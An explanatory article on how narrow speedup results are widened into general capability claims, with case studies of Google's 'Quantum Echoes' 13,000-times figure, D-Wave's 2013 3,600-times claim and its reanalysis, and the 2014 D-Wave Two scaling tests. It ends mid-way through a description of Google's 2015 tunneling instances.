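# How narrow speedup results get retold as general capability claims

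## What a speedup result says, and how its scope gets lost

A speedup is the time a rival method takes divided by the time a new method takes on the same task. If an old program takes an hour and a new one takes a minute, the speedup is 60. Researchers in quantum computing and artificial intelligence publish many such ratios, along with scores on standard tests, and reporters, investors and governments use them to judge how far a technology has come. A speedup holds for the task on which researchers measured it. When people repeat the ratio without naming the task, it becomes a capability claim, which is a statement about what a system can do beyond the tasks it was tested on.

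In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, for example, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025) ran random circuits on 65 qubits of Google's Willow chip. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits. The team ran each circuit forwards, disturbed it, ran it backwards and measured the trace that the disturbance left on another qubit. One circuit took 2.1 hours. The team estimated that Frontier, an American supercomputer, would need about 3.2 years to reach the same accuracy, roughly 13,000 times as long, and concluded that the experiment was "currently" beyond ordinary computers. Live Science opened its report, *Google's breakthrough 'Quantum Echoes' algorithm pushes us closer to useful quantum computing*, by saying that the new algorithm "can solve problems on a quantum processor 13,000 times faster" than the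 best supercomputers. Neowin's headline, *Google's Willow chip runs 13,000x faster than supercomputers*, didn't mention the algorithm.

All three versions give the same figure, but its scope has been lost. A result's scope is the tasks, baseline, measure, settings and date for which it has been shown. A widening is a restatement that leaves out part of the scope, so that the result seems to cover more. Live Science did give limits further down, reporting that the figure came from a benchmarking experiment and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted Google had not set out to solve a commercially useful problem. Even a short text has room for such a limit. Nature Asia's press summary (2025), for example, kept the researchers' description of their circuits as a "toy model".

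### The six parts of a complete result

A complete result names the system, the problem class, the baseline, the measure, the settings and the date.

The system is narrower than a brand name. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, wrote the speedup at problem size N as

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N)

where C(N) is the time on a classical (that is, ordinary) computer and Q(N) the time on the quantum device. Each of the two times, they pointed out, already contains a choice of algorithm as well as a choice of machine. Google's ratio therefore belongs to one algorithm on 65 of Willow's qubits. It does not belong to Willow in general, and still less to quantum computers.

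An instance is one problem with all its numbers filled in, and the problem class is the set from which the tested instances came. Google's instances were circuits on a two-dimensional grid, 23 cycles deep, with fixed two-qubit operations and random one-qubit operations between them. A small change to the class can greatly affect how well an ordinary computer does. On 40-qubit circuits run forward and backward once, an ordinary computer matched the chip's accuracy, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.3 against 5.4, though it needed six days per circuit. On the hardest component of the signal from two such round trips, Google Quantum AI and collaborators found that the same classical method scored only 1.1 against the chip's 3.9, where answers unrelated to the truth would score about 0.7.

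The baseline is the rival method, machine or group of people that researchers measure a result against. Google's 3.2-year baseline is an estimate. The team had 1,200 processors search for up to 24 hours for a way to organise the classical calculation that needed the least computation, then worked out how long Frontier would take to carry out the best plan. A publicly available program for the same search gave plans that needed ten times as much computation. Against that baseline, the same experiment would have had a speedup of about 130,000.

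Calling a quantum device "faster" can mean any of five things, which Rønnow and colleagues rank by how demanding the baseline is. The most demanding is a proof that no classical algorithm can do better. Next is a comparison with the best possible classical algorithm, whether or not anyone has found it. The other three, in descending order, are comparisons with the best available classical algorithm, with some particular classical algorithm, and with a classical algorithm that imitates the device's own approach.

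The measure is whatever the researchers counted, such as seconds or the share of correct answers. McGeoch (2024), in *How NOT to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results*, compares a program that finds the right answer in 60% of runs lasting a second each with one that finds it in 10% of runs lasting a millisecond each. The slower program has the higher success rate, but it takes about two seconds on average to find the right answer, while the faster one takes about 10 milliseconds.

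Settings are choices another team could have made differently, such as time limits, the number of attempts and the effort spent on tuning. McGeoch, who worked for the quantum computer maker D-Wave before retiring, observes that for one much-studied quantum method, finding good settings often takes many orders of magnitude longer than the final run. Most papers on that method do not mention the tuning time.

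A speedup result should include its date because the baselines it is measured against improve. Since 2019, several teams have announced quantum experiments that they said no ordinary computer could match in reasonable time. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports that better classical algorithms have since refuted some of these claims and that many still stand. An old result may therefore be out of date, but its age alone doesn't show that it is.

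### Quantum annealers and AI benchmarks

Measure and settings need special care with a quantum annealer, because a single run of the machine often gives the wrong answer. A quantum annealer is a special-purpose quantum machine that searches for low-energy arrangements of linked two-valued variables. D-Wave makes the best-known ones. Each variable sᵢ is worth +1 or −1. The user picks a number hᵢ for each variable and a number Jᵢⱼ for each linked pair, and these fix the energy of every arrangement:

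E = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The energy works as a penalty score, so lower is better. A positive J lowers the energy when two variables agree, and a negative J lowers it when they differ. Suppose three coworkers all dislike one another and must share two offices, labeled +1 and −1. Set every J to −1 and every h to 0. If all three share one office, the energy is 3. If one of them moves to the other office, it drops to −1. Two offices can't separate every pair, so −1 is the lowest possible energy. Three variables have only eight arrangements, but the D-Wave Two machine that Rønnow and colleagues tested had 503 working variables, and so about 10¹⁵¹ arrangements.

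The machine starts its qubits in a superposition of both values. It then weakens the effect that keeps them in superposition and strengthens the user's h and J. Under ideal conditions and with enough time, the qubits settle into the lowest-energy arrangement. On a real chip, heat and control errors can leave them in a higher-energy one.

The wiring is also a limit, because only physically connected qubits can interact. On the D-Wave Two, the qubits formed two groups, and each connection ran between a qubit in one group and a qubit in the other. Even the office problem does not fit directly, because two of the three colleagues would have to be in the same group, with no connection between them. The user has to tie two qubits together to represent one person. A 500-variable problem that a researcher builds to match the wiring is therefore a different test from one that a customer brings, which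 may need far more than 500 qubits.

Because runs can fail, users repeat them. If one run succeeds with probability q, then R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ᴿ. Setting that to 1% gives

R = log(0.01) / log(1 − q), rounded up.

A success rate of 10% requires 44 runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires 4,603. Multiplying the number of runs, R, by the length of a run gives the time to solution, which is the expected time to find the best answer at least once with a set probability, usually 99%. Rønnow and colleagues distinguish this pure annealing time from wall-clock time, which also includes setting up the problem, cooling the chip and reading out the answer.

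An annealer is a heuristic, which means it looks for good answers quickly without proving anything about them. An exact solver finds the best answer and proves that it is the best, and the proof can take up much of its time. Comparing their speeds therefore means comparing methods that do different jobs. This difficulty applies directly to the best-known annealing headline, a 2013 claim of a 3,600-times speedup.

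In AI the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. With a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, a program compares the model's final answer to each problem with a stored one. The score is the share that match, so 410 correct answers make 82%. Other benchmarks run the model's code against a set of checks, or have human graders or a second model mark the work. The baseline may be an earlier model or a group of people who attempted the same tasks. Settings matter here much as they do for the annealer. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, and the rules give credit if at least one of ten attempts is right, that model's chance of credit on the same problem is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

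### Common widenings

The examples in this table are fictional.

| Widening | What the test showed | What people repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the problem class | A chip sorts nearly ordered lists 50 times faster than a standard program | "Chip sorts data 50 times faster" |
| Dropping the baseline | A route planner is 200 times faster than its maker's 2009 version | "Route planning is now 200 times faster" |
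| Reading a fixed ratio as better scaling | A machine is 100 times faster at every size | "The bigger the problem, the bigger the lead" |
| Reading a test score as fitness for a job | A model answers 90% of the questions in a nursing exam | "AI is ready to work as a nurse" |
| Reading "did once" as "does reliably" | A robot folds a shirt on one try out of 40 | "Robot folds your shirts" |
| Reading a gain on one part as a gain on the whole | A tool halves the time a lawyer takes to draft a contract | "Law firms will close deals twice as fast" |

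When a report omits the problem class, readers and writers supply their own. Neowin gave the 13,000-times figure, then said Google had used the algorithm "for this experiment" to analyse two molecules. This implied that the speedup extended to the molecular analysis, the most interesting application, where nobody had shown one. Google's own account, *A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025), attaches the figure to a set of benchmarking circuits and describes the molecular demonstration, which was separate work, as "not yet beyond classical".

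A single word can also remove the baseline from a speedup claim. Bloomberg Law, in *Google Unveils Quantum Computing Breakthrough on Willow Chip* (2025), reported that the algorithm ran 13,000 times faster "than possible" on the best supercomputer. Google had estimated how long the best method it knew would take, but "possible" also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Bloomberg Law attributed the statement to Google, so the change may have come from the company's announcement.

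Headlines about later experiments follow a similar pattern. *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer a Century* (Starr, 2026) covers a test in which an IBM chip drew a million samples from a random circuit. The headline leaves out the task but keeps a cautious "could". In the article, Starr explains that the 110-year figure is an estimate for one classical method and does not rule out faster ones.

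Scaling is how the time needed grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose two machines both take twice as long for every ten variables added, and one is always 100 times faster. In any given time, the faster machine can handle about 66 more variables than the other, whether the other handles 100 or 10,000. If the faster machine also scaled better, the ratio between their speeds would grow with problem size, and researchers would have to test more than one size to detect that.

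### Amdahl's law

For the jump from part to whole there is an exact check, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. Let a job take time T, and let one part of it use a share p of that time. Make that part k times faster and leave the rest alone. The rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the improved part now takes pT/k. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

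speedup of the whole = T / [(1 − p)T + pT/k] = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k].

If a part taking 5% of the run time becomes 10 times faster, the whole program becomes 1/(0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.05, times faster. A 100-minute job then takes 95.5 minutes. Speeding up the same part further could save at most another half minute, because the rest of the job still takes 95 minutes.

The formula also works in reverse, which is useful in an interview. For a whole job to run twice as fast, the improved part must have taken at least half the original time, however fast it became. If that part became 10 times faster, it must have taken about 56%. Anyone who hears that a tool doubled a team's output by speeding up one task can ask what share of the week that task used to take.

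Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size and that the faster part creates no new work elsewhere, such as extra checking. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more computing power take on larger problems, so the part of the job that benefits grows. His objection is fair, but it supports a claim about doing more work in the same time. A team that can now run a larger simulation in an hour may not be able to finish the old one much sooner.

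### When a broad claim is sound

Some speedup results do justify general claims beyond the instances tested, and a proof gives the strongest support for such claims. Rønnow and colleagues give Grover's search algorithm as perhaps the best-known example in quantum computing. To find one marked item among N, it needs a number of lookups proportional to the square root of N, while every classical method needs a number proportional to N. For a million items, that means about a thousand lookups instead of hundreds of thousands, and the proof applies even to lists that nobody has searched. However, it counts lookups rather than seconds, so a quantum computer with slow lookups could still take longer than a classical one on a list of that length.

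Without a proof, a representative sample can support a claim about the class of problems it came from. Bermejo and colleagues argue that beating a classical method on one circuit is not enough, since that circuit may happen to be unusually hard or easy to simulate. They compare methods on a collection of circuits, typically 50 to 100, from a distribution they define in advance. This is easy for random circuits but not for "business scheduling problems", because there is no list of those to draw from. McGeoch quotes the operations researcher John Hooker, who doubted that anyone would recognise a representative problem set if they saw one. She also describes a paper that announced the first case of a general-purpose quantum computer outperforming an annealer. The paper compared the two on three instances from a published pool of 20, and two of the three were ties, so the claim rested on one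 instance.

Knowing why a result holds can justify extending it to sizes that nobody can test. In Google's experiment, many quantum contributions with different signs reinforce or cancel one another. Mi and Kechedzhi explain that a large family of classical methods uses ordinary probabilities, which are never negative, and so makes errors it cannot control. This is a reason to expect those methods to fail at 65 qubits, where no one can compute the exact answer. Bermejo and colleagues similarly argue that another classical method, which relies on compressing the quantum state, will struggle because these circuits produce states too entangled to compress. The computation required therefore grows exponentially, they argue, and their simulations of up to 28 qubits were consistent with this.

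Such an argument rules out only the methods to which it applies. Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, found a fast classical algorithm for the same kind of task by exploiting the chaos that others had treated as the obstacle. Their circuits arrange the qubits in a line, while Google's arrange them in a grid. The number of configurations the algorithm must track grows only polynomially with circuit depth on a line, but faster than any polynomial on a grid. Liu and colleagues call whether Google's advantage will hold an open problem. A headline announcing that ordinary computers had caught up with Willow would leave out the problem class, as the 2025 headlines did.

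## Check the baseline: the 3,600-times claim of 2013

A speedup is a ratio of two running times, and only one of them comes from the new machine. Before repeating the ratio, a reader should find out which competitor the researchers chose and whether they gave it the same task. In the best-known speedup claim in quantum annealing, the new machine goes from much faster to clearly slower when it is compared with a different competitor.

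In May 2013 Catherine McGeoch, a computer scientist at Amherst College, and Cong Wang, a graduate student at Simon Fraser University, presented *Experimental Evaluation of an Adiabatic Quantum System for Combinatorial Optimization*. They had tested a D-Wave machine with 439 working qubits on three kinds of problem. They reported that on one kind, the best rival program took about 3,600 times as long as the D-Wave hardware.

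### How McGeoch and Wang got 3,600

For that test they built 600 random instances on the chip's own wiring, 100 at each of six sizes from 32 to 439 variables. Every h and every J was +1 or −1 at random. Sanjeeb Dash and Jean-François Puget, two IBM researchers who reran the test for the Mathematical Optimization Society's *OPTIMA* (2015), explain the timing. The D-Wave machine needed 201 milliseconds of overhead per instance and 0.29 milliseconds for each run. McGeoch and Wang always asked for 1,000 runs and kept the best answer, so every instance took

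201 + 1,000 × 0.29 = 491 milliseconds.

Three programs competed on one core of an ordinary workstation, with up to 1,800 seconds each. Two were exact solvers: CPLEX, a commercial package from IBM, and akmaxsat. The third used tabu search, a heuristic that steps from one answer to a neighbouring one and avoids those it has tried recently. None of them beat D-Wave's answer on any of the 600 instances, and CPLEX confirmed that 585 of D-Wave's answers were the best possible. CPLEX was the strongest of the three programs at the largest size, and its time gives the famous ratio:

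1,800 / 0.491 ≈ 3,666.

The 1,800 seconds was a time limit, and the 0.491 seconds followed from the decision to do 1,000 runs, so neither measures when a solver first reached its best answer. *A Note on QUBO Instances Defined on Chimera Graphs* (Dash, 2013) reports that D-Wave usually had its best answer by about a quarter of a second. CPLEX may also have had good answers well before the limit. When Dash and Puget ran it in much the same way on the 439-variable instances, after 600 seconds it had the best answer for about a third of them and was within 0.3% on all the rest, though it was still far from proving how good those answers were.

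The comparison is lopsided because an exact solver such as CPLEX has to prove that its answer is the best possible, and D-Wave does not. CPLEX splits the possible arrangements into groups and calculates a limit on how good any arrangement in each group could be. If that limit is worse than the best answer so far, it discards the group. It stops only when no remaining group could contain a better answer. D-Wave stops after returning 1,000 candidates. In *Quantum annealing*, a July 2013 talk, Troyer, Martinis and colleagues (2013) described the comparison as one between a "special purpose heuristic device" and a "general purpose exact solver".

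The 3,600 figure also covers only one of the three kinds of problem. The other two did not fit the chip's wiring, so McGeoch and Wang used Blackbox, a D-Wave program that alternates ordinary heuristic search with calls to the chip. On weighted Max-2SAT, a logic problem, Blackbox, akmaxsat and tabu search all found the best answers in about the same time. On the quadratic assignment problem, Blackbox found the best solution in 28 of 33 cases, against nine for tabu search, which is a good result for D-Wave but not a speedup of thousands of times.

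### The same test with other rivals

Dash and Puget began by keeping CPLEX, in the same version, and changing only how they wrote the problem down. CPLEX works with variables x that are 0 or 1, so each s becomes 2x − 1, and the energy then contains products such as xᵢxⱼ. McGeoch and Wang had used the part of CPLEX that handles such products directly. Dash and Puget replaced each product with a new variable z and added four conditions:

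z ≤ xᵢ, z ≤ xⱼ, z ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1, z ≥ 0

If either x is 0, z has to be 0, and if both are 1, z has to be 1. So z always equals the product, and the best arrangement doesn't change. But the problem is now linear, so CPLEX can add further conditions that tighten its limits, which lets it discard groups much sooner.

With this change, CPLEX solved the 439-variable instances in 26 seconds on average and 94 at most, including the proof of optimality. This reduces D-Wave's speedup to about 52 times on average, or 191 times in the worst case. Dash and Puget adjusted some of CPLEX's settings, and without those adjustments it could take about ten times as long. They thought this fair, since McGeoch and Wang had also run a pilot study to find good settings. When Dash and Puget gave CPLEX the right answer at the start, it still needed 23 seconds on average, so it was spending nearly all of its time on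 the proof.

Ordinary computers were faster than the D-Wave machine when their software didn't have to prove that its answer was the best one. One such method is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to an arrangement, accepting many bad changes at first and fewer later. A group that included Troyer, a physicist at ETH Zurich, had written a fast version for problems with D-Wave's wiring, and it took about 0.02 seconds on 512-variable instances of the same type. Alex Selby, who had joined the argument in the comments of a blog, wrote a program that needed about 0.01 seconds for 439-variable instances. Even a very simple search by Dash and Puget, which flips whichever variable helps most and shuffles a few when it gets stuck, found the best answer to at least 99 of the 100 largest instances in a quarter of a second.

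Each figure in the table is a rival's time divided by D-Wave's. A figure below 1 means D-Wave was slower. The last column counts only the 1,000 runs, not the 201 milliseconds of overhead.

| Rival | Rival's time (seconds) | Speedup, D-Wave at 0.491 s | Speedup, D-Wave at 0.29 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, original formulation, at the time limit | 1,800 | 3,666 | 6,207 |
| CPLEX, linear formulation, slowest instance | 94 | 191 | 323 |
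| CPLEX, linear formulation, average | 26 | 52 | 88 |
| Simple local search, four cores | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Simulated annealing, eight cores | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Selby's program, one core | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Leaving out the overhead raises every speedup by about 70%. A press officer could defend that choice as a measure of the chip alone, but a customer has to wait for the overhead too. Changing the baseline has a far larger effect, shrinking the ratio by a factor of 180,000 from the top row to the bottom.

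These ratios are rough. McGeoch and Wang ran CPLEX on a 2.4 GHz workstation processor, Dash and Puget on a 2.2 GHz laptop chip, and Selby's program ran on a third machine. The simulated annealing code had eight cores. The two fastest heuristics solved instances very like McGeoch and Wang's, but not the same ones, and they find the best answer with high probability rather than every time. These differences are far too small to explain a gap of 25 or 50 times. McGeoch and Wang estimated that the next version of the D-Wave chip was three to five times faster, which would cut its time from 491 milliseconds to about 100 to 160. That would beat the simple local search but not the other two heuristics.

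Both sides also had commercial interests. D-Wave had paid McGeoch as a consultant, and Dash and Puget worked for the company that sells CPLEX.

Two further results from the reanalysis are reasons to be careful about using CPLEX as a baseline at all. When Dash and Puget set every h to 0, the linear version became very hard to solve, and some 439-variable instances took more than 20,000 seconds even on four cores. A D-Wave machine that solved those in its usual 491 milliseconds would have had a speedup of over 40,000. Yet simulated annealing solved instances of that type in about 0.12 seconds.

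The other result could have misled a sceptic, because McGeoch and Wang's paper gave the wrong recipe for its random instances. Dash at first used that recipe to generate 512-variable instances, and CPLEX solved them to proven optimality in less than 0.2 seconds on average. Anyone who stopped there could have announced that an exact solver had beaten D-Wave. McGeoch and Geordie Rose, D-Wave's founder, told the IBM researchers about the mistake and sent them the real instances, which were much harder. A reader who wants to check a speedup should ask for the instance files as well as the description.

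### How one program became all computers

McGeoch and Wang stated the limits of their results on the first page. They wrote that the results were "snapshots" of particular programs on particular inputs, "nothing more", and that better solvers would probably appear. They named CPLEX and the problem size in the same sentence as the 3,600-times figure.

Amherst College announced the work on 8 May, a week before the conference, under the headline *In first head-to-head speed test with conventional computing, quantum computer wins*. Rooney (2013) wrote that the machine could solve problems "thousands of times faster than conventional computing methods can". This dropped the problem class and widened the baseline from three programs to conventional computing in general. Further down, Rooney quoted McGeoch as saying that the figure held for the exact problem the machine was built to solve, at the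 sizes she had tested. On more general problems, she said, the machine was only competitive with the best she had looked at. She called the study "a first word" rather than the last. But she also widened the baseline, to "anything I'm aware of".

On 16 May *Nature* reported that Google and NASA were getting a D-Wave machine. The version in Scientific American's *Google and NASA Snap Up Quantum Computer D-Wave Two* (2013) kept the problem class but replaced the program with "a leading conventional computer". The choice of software on the conventional computer decided the result, but a reader would picture a contest between two pieces of hardware. The article did quote Daniel Lidar of the University of Southern California, whose group had tested an earlier D-Wave machine: "Every problem we have tested can still be solved faster on classical computers." Live Science's *Why Are Google & NASA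 Getting a Quantum Computer?* repeated a similar phrase from the *New York Times*, "a conventional computing system", and also included Lidar's remark.

The BBC, as quoted in *OPTIMA*, described a machine "said to be up to 3,600 times faster than conventional computers". This description omits the problem class and the specific rival the machine was compared with. "Said to be" and "up to" make the claim more cautious, but they don't help a reader guess either omitted detail.

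The 3,600-times figure came from a comparison with one core of a workstation, but by 2015 some accounts described the competing computer as a supercomputer. The World Economic Forum (2015) said that D-Wave had raced "a top-of-the-range desktop computer", then in the next sentence called the same computer a "state-of-the-art supercomputer". That December, SiliconANGLE's *Google claims a giant leap forward in quantum computing* (2015) reported that D-Wave should "in theory" be 3,600 times faster than the most powerful supercomputer.

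### What McGeoch and D-Wave replied

Scott Aaronson called the comparison with CPLEX "rigged" in his blog post *D-Wave* (2013). He pointed out that Troyer's simulated annealing code was about 15 times faster than D-Wave's machine, and that this result was already public when the press reported the 3,600-times claim.

Rose replied, correctly, that Troyer had not yet had access to the machine McGeoch tested. The factor of 15 came from the D-Wave One, an older model with 108 working qubits, which Rose agreed was "really slow". He wrote that dedicated solvers could not beat the newer chip, at least on certain types of problem. He also objected that CPLEX was not the only software compared with the chip, and that it was more than an exact solver. Both points are correct as far as they go, since the test included tabu search and CPLEX produces usable answers before it finishes a proof. But his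 claim about the newer chip did not last, as Selby posted his program within three weeks, and by July Troyer and colleagues were reporting that well-optimised code on a single processor could match the D-Wave Two on the random problems they had tried.

McGeoch replied in the comments under Aaronson's post in early June. She explained that a prospective customer had set the broad terms of the tests, including which solvers to use, as a condition of buying, and that D-Wave had hired her to check and refine the plan. The aim was to compare D-Wave's products with software anyone could get. "Our tests were never meant to be used to compare platform speeds," she wrote. She did not find a factor of 3,600 on one problem class all that impressive for a dedicated chip. She also said she would have asked to borrow the simulated annealing code if she had known about it.

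She also told Aaronson that reporters had misquoted her. *USA Today* had her saying the machine was 3,600 times faster than "its nearest competitor", but she had meant the nearest of the three programs in the test. She thought some of Selby's conclusions rested on wrong assumptions about her experiments. She also considered both her own study and the USC one far too small to settle the wider question. Aaronson apologised for a personal remark and said he had not meant "rigged" to imply dishonesty. He did not withdraw his main point that nobody had yet shown a practical benefit from the machine.

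Rose had by then claimed that D-Wave had built a computer "better at something than any other option available". Supporting that claim would require a much stronger baseline than the one in McGeoch's test. When a commenter asked McGeoch whether she agreed, she said it depended on what one meant by "available" and "better", and that she would rather stay out of it.

### Choosing the baseline

McGeoch and her critics were partly answering different questions. Troyer wrote in his column for *OPTIMA* that a scientist may want to compare a special-purpose device with special-purpose code, while a practitioner may reasonably compare a commercial device with the best general-purpose commercial package.

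Default software is the right baseline for someone deciding whether to replace the package they use now. McGeoch defended it on those grounds, noting that the price of a D-Wave machine would buy 10,000 desktop computers that could all run CPLEX. The test should then use the buyer's own problems, and someone competent should run the software. Problems built on D-Wave's wiring are doubtful stand-ins for most customers' problems, though McGeoch argued that some machine-learning methods allow problems to be chosen to fit it. Warning signs include a baseline time that equals the time limit, tuning on only one side, and counting time spent on a proof the buyer doesn't need.

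D-Wave's own hardware has also been the baseline in a claim like this. In 2024 the company Q-CTRL claimed that a method it had run on IBM's quantum processors had a significant advantage over a D-Wave annealer. In *A comment on comparing optimization on D-Wave and IBM quantum processors*, McGeoch, Chern and colleagues (2024) objected to how the comparison had treated their machine, and ran the annealer themselves with a simple, unoptimised workflow.

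**The best tuned program** is the right comparison when a headline sets a new machine against "conventional computers" or "any other option". Troyer's group spent a few months on its code. Aaronson defended writing special software to beat one machine, arguing that D-Wave had spent about $100 million on hardware for this one problem, so a professor and a few postdocs could surely spend a few months. His argument is convincing for a claim about what ordinary computers can do, but less so for a company with a new kind of problem every week and nobody to write the code. This baseline also changes quickly. In June 2013 Dash's note gave a time of about 0.2 seconds for Selby's program, and a later version gives 0.01. If a paper includes no specialised program, or ends by suggesting that someone should try one, the machine has not yet been tested against this baseline. McGeoch and Wang's paper ended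 with such a suggestion. By 2017 McGeoch was working at D-Wave, and her group had a new claim of a 2,500-times speedup. In *Insert D-Wave Post Here*, Aaronson reported with some approval that this claim included comparisons with simulated annealing and with Selby's method.

**Running the same method on ordinary hardware** helps to show whether the new hardware contributes anything. For an annealer, this means using a program that simulates quantum annealing step by step. Aaronson noted that the D-Wave One was faster than such a simulation but slower than plain simulated annealing. A press officer who knew only about the simulation could have truthfully announced a speedup over "a classical computer". When a new machine is compared with a simulation of itself, it is worth asking whether anyone has also tried a method that ordinary computers are good at.

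## Check the problem class and the scaling: the tests of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 a team of physicists tested the D-Wave Two on random problems and found no speedup. In December 2015 Google reported that the next model, the D-Wave 2X, was 100 million times faster than an ordinary processor core. Both teams used simulated annealing as a baseline, and both results are sound. The tests differed mainly in problem class. Before applying either result to other problems, a reader has to check whether those problems resemble the tested instances and, if they are larger, how the speedup changes with size.

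### The least demanding kind of speedup

The 2014 team, Rønnow and colleagues, named their five comparisons. From most to least demanding, a speedup can be *provable*, *strong*, *quantum* (over the best available classical algorithm), *potential* (over a particular one) or *limited* (over one that imitates the device's approach). Anyone can get a potential speedup by choosing a slow classical algorithm for the comparison. Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers has a quantum speedup because it needs far fewer steps than any known classical method, but the speedup isn't provable because nobody has shown that a fast classical method can't exist.

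The D-Wave test checked for a limited speedup, mainly by comparing the machine with simulated annealing. A negative result is informative because a machine that can't beat simulated annealing on a set of instances can't beat the best available program on them either, since that program is at least as fast.

The team measured time to solution. The shortest anneal on the D-Wave Two lasted 20 microseconds, so an instance with a 10% success rate, which needs 44 runs for 99% confidence, takes 880 microseconds of annealing. For a 503-variable problem, a user would wait about 20.6 milliseconds, because programming the chip took 16.6 milliseconds and each run took 90.5 microseconds including readout. Rønnow and colleagues report both times but base their conclusions about scaling on annealing time alone, because it outgrows the rest on large problems.

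### How a fixed run time fakes good scaling

Very short runs nearly all fail. Longer runs succeed more often, but past a certain point the extra time adds little. Each problem size therefore has a best run length, which is generally longer for larger problems. The D-Wave Two could not run for less than 20 microseconds, and Rønnow and colleagues found that this was longer than the best length at every size they tested.

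In an example with invented numbers, an annealer works best on a small problem with 1-microsecond runs that succeed half the time. Seven runs give 99% confidence and take 7 microseconds in total. If the machine can't run for less than 20 microseconds, one run is enough, but it takes 20 microseconds. On a large problem, 20 microseconds is the best run length, and the 44 runs needed take 880 microseconds.

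| | Small problem (microseconds) | Large problem (microseconds) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealer, best run length | 7 | 880 | 126 times |
| Annealer, runs fixed at 20 microseconds | 20 | 880 | 44 times |
| Rival program | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |

With the best run lengths, the annealer's speedup falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as the problem grows. With the fixed run length, it appears to rise from 0.5 to 1.1, but only because that run length wastes time on the small problem. A reader who extrapolated from the apparent rise would predict a large advantage on bigger problems.

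Rønnow and colleagues deliberately produced this illusion with two ordinary programs, simulated annealing and a simulation of quantum annealing. When they tuned both programs at every problem size, the simulation became slower relative to simulated annealing as the problems grew, but fixing its runs at 10,000 steps made it appear to become relatively faster.

Overlong runs on small problems can only make the speedup look as if it grows faster than it does, so a rising curve proves little. A falling curve is better evidence because, as long as the best run length increases with problem size, correcting the error would only make the curve fall more steeply. Readers can check for this error by finding the run length the researchers used at each size. If it never rises above the machine's minimum, the scaling result is unreliable.

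### Discounting parallel hardware

A quantum annealer uses one qubit per variable and works on all of them at once, while a single processor core updates variables a few at a time. Going from 50 variables to 500 gives the core ten times as much work per step. It gives the annealer ten times as many working qubits. The ratio between their times therefore rises tenfold, even if nothing quantum is happening, and a purely classical chip with one small circuit per variable would get the same benefit. To remove it, Rønnow and colleagues divide by the number of variables:

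S(N) ∝ (T_SA / T_DW) × (1 / N)

T_SA is the time for simulated annealing on one processor, and T_DW is D-Wave's time. The discount is also fair because a 512-qubit chip has room for ten copies of a 50-variable problem, so running only one leaves most of the chip idle and makes it look slow on small problems. The discount matters for deciding whether quantum effects cause an advantage to grow, but a buyer who wants to know which of two machines will finish first doesn't need it.

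### Typical instances and hard ones

Two instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, and the device and its rival may not find the same ones hard. Here are three invented instances:

| Instance | Classical program | Annealer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 |
| B | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | 5 |
| C | 100 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 0.1 |

The median speedup is 5. But a user with a stream of such problems doesn't know in advance which will be like C, so they have to allow enough time for it every time. They must allow 100 seconds for the classical program and 1,000 for the annealer, so for this user the annealer is ten times slower.

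Rønnow and colleagues call the user's calculation the ratio of quantiles. To get it, one finds the time each method needs to solve, say, 99% of the instances and divides one time by the other. For the quantiles of the ratio, one first divides the two times for each instance and then ranks the results. These quantiles can reveal a group of instances that suit the device, which is useful to a physicist who wants to understand it. Anyone who reports a "typical" speedup should say which measure they used.

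### What the 503-qubit test found

The team generated random instances on the chip's own wiring, with every h set to zero. In one version, each J was +1 or −1. In another, each J was one of 14 values between −1 and 1, which made the problems harder but also more sensitive to the roughly 5% error in the chip's settings.

On the 503-variable instances, the D-Wave Two was sometimes up to 10 times faster than simulated annealing in pure annealing time, but in many cases it was at least 100 times slower, and it never solved some instances. Measured by the ratio of quantiles, its speedup generally rose at small sizes and fell at large ones, so Rønnow and colleagues found no limited speedup. The instance-by-instance comparison was less clear because, with J at +1 or −1, D-Wave's advantage on its more favourable instances kept growing with size. The team warned that the overlong runs could have caused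 this growth, which did not appear when J took more values.

Someone could accurately quote either "10 times faster" or "100 times slower" from this test. Rønnow and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than either figure suggests, writing that their results "do not rule out the possibility of speedup for other classes of problems". They listed several possible reasons for the lack of a speedup: quantum annealing might have no advantage on this problem class, the chip might be too noisy to show one, or calibration errors might be hiding a speedup that error correction could reveal.

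*Glassy Chimeras could be blind to quantum speedup* (2014) had already presented evidence that random problems on D-Wave's wiring have no pronounced energy barriers at low temperatures. An energy barrier is a set of bad arrangements that separates a fairly good arrangement from a better one. Quantum annealing should be good at getting through these barriers, so a test without them may favour classical annealing. A sceptic who cited the 2014 test result as proof that quantum annealers are no faster than ordinary computers would have left out the problem class, just as enthusiasts did with the 3,600-times figure.

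### Google's 100-million-times result

Google researchers Denchev, Boixo and colleagues (2015) designed the instances in *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* to contain energy barriers. They built them from pairs of eight-variable clusters. Every link within a pair lowers the energy when the two variables it connects agree. In one cluster, strong settings (h = −1) hold all eight variables at −1. In the other, weaker settings (h = 0.44) pull the variables towards +1, and early in a run they go that way. However, the pair's energy is lowest when all 16 variables are at −1.

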